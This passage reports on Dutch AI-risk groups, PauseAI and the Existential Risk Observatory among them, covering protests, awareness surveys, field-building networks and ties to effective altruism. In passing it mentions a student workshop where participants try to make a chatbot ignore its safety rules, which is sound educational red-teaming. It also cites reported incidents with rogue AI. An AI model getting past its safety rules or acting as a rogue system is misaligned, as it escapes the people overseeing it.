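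A bigger protest took place in Amsterdam on 6 November 2026, when activists occupied the building site of a Microsoft data centre. The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") called the protest, and Extinction Rebellion and pro-Palestinian activists joined. *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (eNCA, 2026) put their number at several hundred. They climbed over the fences, and some went up a crane while others clashed with police. *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that they objected to Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military, among other things, and claimed that the project gets round a national ban on very large data centres. In *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (ABC News, 2026), a spokesman for Geef Tegengas also objected to low-quality AI content, surveillance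 and AI warfare, but did not mention human extinction.

There is no sign that PauseAI took part in the occupation, which would have broken its own rules. It called its Brussels demonstration of February 2026 "peaceful, lawful, and authorized" and asked participants to read a code of conduct first. It fears that any link with violence would destroy its legitimacy, and it refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. The occupation drew more than ten times as many people as the ASML protest and made international news. It is impossible to tell how much the tactics contributed, because the activists also had a concrete local target and the support of several established movements.

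### The Observatory's case for awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory starts earlier, with people who have never connected AI with extinction. At its founding, it prioritized traditional media over social media. It wanted its message to be consistent with existing research and to avoid spreading dangerous information. A newspaper article has an editor and room for qualifications, so it probably suits a careful message better than a short post does.

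The Observatory also tries to measure whether awareness is growing. Since December 2022 its surveys have asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware, while "technology" is too vague to count. The question does not mention AI, so it picks up what people think of on their own. The Existential Risk Observatory used the online panel Prolific to recruit 300 English-speaking adults in the United States, and reported these results:

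| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

With 300 respondents in each survey, chance alone could shift the latest figures by about five percentage points either way. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent could therefore be noise, but the rise from 24 to 34 per cent is probably real, at least among the kind of people who join Prolific. They take online studies for money and may follow technology more closely than most. Barten himself called the method rough because some respondents do not take the questions seriously. He did not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself but had more confidence in the upward trend.

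An early Dutch survey found awareness of about 11 per cent, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later asked people in Britain nearly the same question. No newer Dutch figure is known, so the surveys cannot show whether awareness has grown in the Netherlands, where the Observatory began.

The British survey, in the summer of 2024, had 1,452 respondents, also from Prolific. Rethink Priorities weighted their answers to match the adult population. AI came up in 9 per cent of the answers, far behind climate change (58 per cent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42) and pandemics (37). In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list of threats, about 17 per cent chose AI. Some people apparently find the risk plausible when they see it listed but would not think of it themselves, or would be embarrassed to mention it.

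The British results also suggest that the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys may miss some people who know about AI risk. When the Observatory published the 24 per cent figure, a reader objected that someone might know about the risk but consider three other dangers more likely. Barten doubted that this had much effect, arguing that few people have three other serious extinction worries. But most of the British respondents named three things, and three dangers were each named far more often than AI.

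Even a perfect measurement would not show that the Observatory's work caused the rise. Barten suggested that the latest jump came from faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents with rogue AI. The surveys better support another part of his case, because respondents aware of the risk often favored strong measures such as a government-mandated pause.

Supporting a measure in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction do not mobilise the public, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate an AI takeover to their own lives. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.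 Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though young adults ranked it fourth.

The test compared messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked theme might persuade a fair number of people. It also recorded what respondents found compelling, not what they did afterwards. Still, the result is awkward for both organisations. It is more awkward for PauseAI because it needs large numbers of ordinary people to join, write letters and turn up at protests, while the Observatory can make progress by persuading editors and officials.

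Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create political demand for stronger rules on AI. Meindertsma made a similar choice in 2023, when he toned down the language about extinction in a petition to win more signatures. But Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether people who join over everyday concerns would go on to support a pause. A parent worried about a child's attachment to a chatbot, for example, might be satisfied with an age limit.

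## Their place among Dutch AI safety and effective altruism groups

Most Dutch groups concerned about advanced AI concentrate on field-building (recruiting and training people who might work on AI safety, and introducing them to each other) and do little campaigning. A student who takes an introductory course may need years to become a researcher or civil servant, while PauseAI needs people who will come to a protest next month. Both kinds of group draw on the same small pool of people who already worry about AI.

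### The Coordination Forum of 2023

In the autumn of 2023, PauseAI and the Observatory joined a new national forum with the field-building groups. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) reports on its first two meetings. James Herbert is a co-director of Effective Altruism Netherlands (EA Netherlands), and HenningB is a forum username. The other members were university groups from Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht, and the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which supports local groups across Europe. Each member group sent one or two people. Nobody represented AI policy groups or independent researchers.

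Until then, contact between the groups had mostly been sporadic and informal, and the university groups had run their introductory courses separately. The convenors wanted the groups to know what the others were doing and to agree on priorities. They planned to meet regularly for two quarters and then judge whether the forum was useful.

They also asked local organisers how many people had finished an introductory course or attended a hackathon, a short event where teams work on a small project:

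| City | Finished a course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

These figures exclude Eindhoven, whose group ran both courses and hackathons, so the totals are probably too low. Even so, far more people showed interest than became closely involved. Groups in four cities hosted a virtual talk by OpenAI researchers that over 1,500 people attended, about nine times as many as had finished a course. The national WhatsApp group had 115 members.

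The members named ten bottlenecks. People who had finished a course found few practical projects, few academics willing to support one, few jobs and no clear next step. The groups themselves were short of organisational capacity, coordinated poorly, did not tell each other about opportunities and had no shared theory of change (an account of how their work would reduce the risk). Members also complained of too little activism and public awareness, and of a media taboo on catastrophic risks. The word "taboo" was probably too strong, since a Dutch newspaper had interviewed Stuart Russell about the subject that year.

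HenningB and Herbert did not say which groups raised which bottlenecks, so the wish for more activism may have come only from the two campaigning organisations. The convenors did not include it in their summary of the main challenges, which they listed as limited capacity, the gap after the introductory course and a lack of senior mentors.

The members then voted for three goals for the first half of 2024. They would try out three activities for people who had finished a course, draw up a strategy for approaching established academics, and organise a national event for at least 200 people. HenningB and Herbert also described the national event as advocacy, so it was probably the goal PauseAI and the Observatory could have contributed to most.

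Small working groups were supposed to carry out these plans. After the second meeting, the convenors dropped the idea because members lacked the capacity to contribute much. They expected the forum to do little more than share information. The target of 200 people was realistic, as the Observatory's first Amsterdam debate had drawn more bookings than that. But the debate had taken weeks of full-time work, which student volunteers could hardly have spared.

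It is unclear whether the forum continued into 2024, and no national event of this kind is known to have taken place. The closest known event was *EAGxUtrecht 2024*, a general effective altruism conference held in July.

### Two national organisations

A later essay on field-building, *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, argues that a country with several local groups already has the prototype of a national organisation, because the groups only have to coordinate with each other. The Dutch forum's experience suggests this is too optimistic, since the groups did meet but nobody had time for the extra work of coordinating.

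The next known plan was to pay someone to set up a national body. In an undated notice, *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, ENAIS sought a director for 20 to 40 hours a week, with a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000, though it had not yet secured the money. The director would organise courses, give career advice and bring people together. The proposed measures of success included how many people entered research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety careers, but did not include public awareness.

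Barten co-signed the notice as director of the Observatory, alongside Herbert and five others. Nobody signed for PauseAI. ENAIS also named the Observatory among the existing organisations that the new director should support, and did not mention PauseAI. That list ended in "etc.", so the omission may not have been deliberate. Still, this is the clearest sign that field-builders counted the Observatory, but not PauseAI, as a partner.

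The Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS) launched in 2025 at an evening event in Amsterdam that it hosted with EA Netherlands and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, the evening also included a talk on the geopolitics of AI, and 37 people had signed up. DNAIS may be the body that ENAIS wanted to create, since people from EA Netherlands and BlueDot had signed the earlier notice, but this is unconfirmed.

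Another national organisation, Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), grew out of the student group in Groningen. It has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, co-directed the Groningen group and had been pushing for a national body. He lists DNAIS among SAIN's collaborations, so the two presumably do not see each other as rivals, though it is unclear how they divide the work.

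Neither PauseAI nor the Observatory co-hosted the launch of DNAIS, and Müller does not list either as a partner of SAIN. Their supporters may attend courses and meetings as individuals, but neither organisation has a known formal role in DNAIS or SAIN.

### The university groups

Groningen has the longest list of activities. Müller reports that more than 100 students, in at least nine cohorts, have taken SAIN's course on AI safety, ethics and society. SAIN has four experienced research supervisors. It has also worked with the nearby municipality of Westerkwartier on a framework for governing AI. Müller also helped develop EU-Agent-Bench, which tests whether AI agents break EU law.

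The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) also tries to reach the public. Its *Practicing Public Outreach* announced a newsletter on subjects from bias to extinction, which the group hoped to publish weekly. AISIG told LessWrong readers that they would probably learn nothing new from it. Like the Observatory's newspaper articles, the newsletter is for people new to the subject. But AISIG aims to inform readers and support solutions in general, and it is not known to have demanded a pause or a treaty.

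In Utrecht, SAIN offers an introductory course and courses on governance and technical safety. One technical lecture, announced in SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Technical Course 4*, covered the reinforcement learning methods that developers use to train language models. Students had to attend in person and complete the programming exercises to get a certificate. SAIN Utrecht's *AI Safety Workshop*, planned for 1 September 2026, required no technical knowledge. Participants would try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, discuss why that was possible, and hear about courses, fellowships and careers in research and policy. PauseAI would probably end a similar session by asking people to join a protest or write to a politician.

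The Amsterdam group started in September 2023. Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, reported that it grew in a year from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Leonard Bereska, a co-founder, approached lecturers personally and got AI safety into existing courses at the University of Amsterdam. He had not expected so many students to take an interest, and said they were the most concerned. By early 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam was offering technical and governance courses using BlueDot's curriculum, discussion groups, hackathons and research on what happens inside neural networks. Müller now counts Amsterdam as a SAIN chapter.

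Some leaders of AI Safety Amsterdam have aims that would fit well at PauseAI. On the group's website, co-director Ana Paula Castillo calls community mobilisation key and says she wants to "push back against inevitability narratives", meaning claims that nobody can stop or redirect AI. However, the activities the group lists are mainly courses, talks and research.

Less is known about the groups in the other three cities. The Delft AI Safety Initiative describes programmes, hackathons and events for students and academics. The Eindhoven AI Safety Team offers a place to learn about and discuss the risks, and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative does the same with a focus on governance. None of the three is known to have been active in 2026, so they may now be inactive.

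Small groups can now get some of the help they lacked in 2023. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) offered to handle applications and scheduling and train discussion leaders for any local group that wanted to run a five-week introductory course early in 2026. It is unclear whether any Dutch group accepted.

### Ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism has supplied many of these groups with organisers, readers and meeting space. Jelle Donders founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in both Eindhoven and Tilburg. He spent a year on community building with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement. According to *Jelle Donders*, published by the Foresight Institute, he is now working towards a Dutch AI Security Institute, a government body that would presumably resemble the British one.

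Amsterdam is one of the largest effective altruism hubs in the world, according to a survey of the movement's members cited in EA Netherlands' *Announcing EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (2025). EA Netherlands has paid staff, a co-working space and an introductory programme whose participation grew by 140 per cent in 2025. Its work covers global health, animal welfare and climate change as well as AI.

When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself on the effective altruism movement's forum in 2021, it claimed "significant overlap" with the movement and offered to cooperate wherever possible. Its audience and its openness to funding gave it a reason to stress what they shared, but later events support the claim. The Observatory received money from the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, and Barten joined EA Netherlands and others in the plan for a national field-building body.

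The Observatory also shared its campaigning lessons on the forum. In *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs to raise AI xrisk*, it advised readers who wanted to meet politicians to publish in mainstream media, build a network and have good policy proposals. It had a freelance public relations specialist and a volunteer lobbyist, and recommended hiring for both roles if the budget allowed. It had promoted the debate through its own social media and the venue, among other channels. There is no known count of how many of the people who booked came from effective altruism, so a full hall is weak evidence of how much the Observatory depended on the movement.

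PauseAI is not known to have made a similar statement, and its documented ties are mostly practical. EA Amsterdam, the local effective altruism group, invited Marnix van der Schoot of PauseAI to its event *Should we pause AI?* to argue for a pause and describe a realistic strategy for achieving one. A discussion followed, and 18 people attended. The announcement is undated, but it mentions an AI that finds security flaws experts had missed for decades, so the talk was probably in 2026. Hosting the talk does not mean that the group endorsed PauseAI's demand.

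PauseAI has also taken steps towards the Dutch chapter it lacked. PauseAI NL announced a "foundational event" at EA Netherlands' address in Amsterdam, where participants would brainstorm the chapter's goals and hear how it would be structured. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, was to join remotely to teach participants how to pitch to different audiences, and Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany would speak in person about approaching politicians. The latest known copy of the event page, which is undated, lists only eight sign-ups, and it is unclear whether a working chapter resulted. The location is weak evidence of support from EA Netherlands, since many groups may use its rooms.

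EA Netherlands held its conference in Amsterdam from 12 to 14 December 2025, and 517 people attended. PauseAI held its ASML protest in the same city on 13 December, with about 25 people. Even if every protester had come from the conference, they would have made up less than 5 per cent of its attendance. The low number does not show that attendees opposed protest, since many had come for other causes and sessions were running that day. Although the two groups share an audience, there is no sign that the organisers coordinated the events.

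Neither PauseAI nor the Observatory was in the EAGxAmsterdam 2025 programme. EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* (2025) lists a workshop by Müller and Andres Jimenez Nanhekhan of DNAIS on running an AI safety group, a session on involving more people in a movement, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who campaigns for binding international limits on AI. EA Netherlands was therefore willing to feature campaigners, but it is unknown why it chose these and not the two Dutch organisations.

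There is no known open dispute among Dutch effective altruists about protest or public campaigning. The closest thing to one is the forum's 2023 complaint that its members had no shared theory of change, but this could refer to many other disagreements.

There is a more general argument for keeping AI safety groups separate from effective altruism. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* points out that organisers cannot easily advertise an effective altruism conference to outsiders as one about AI safety. Too much attention to AI could also drive away people better suited to other causes. The first problem matters most for PauseAI, which wants to organise ordinary voters. *De Groene Amsterdammer* had already portrayed Meindertsma and Barten as followers of an international movement with billionaires' money, and meeting at an effective altruism office could reinforce that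 impression. But a chapter with eight sign-ups may struggle to find a room and a sympathetic audience elsewhere.
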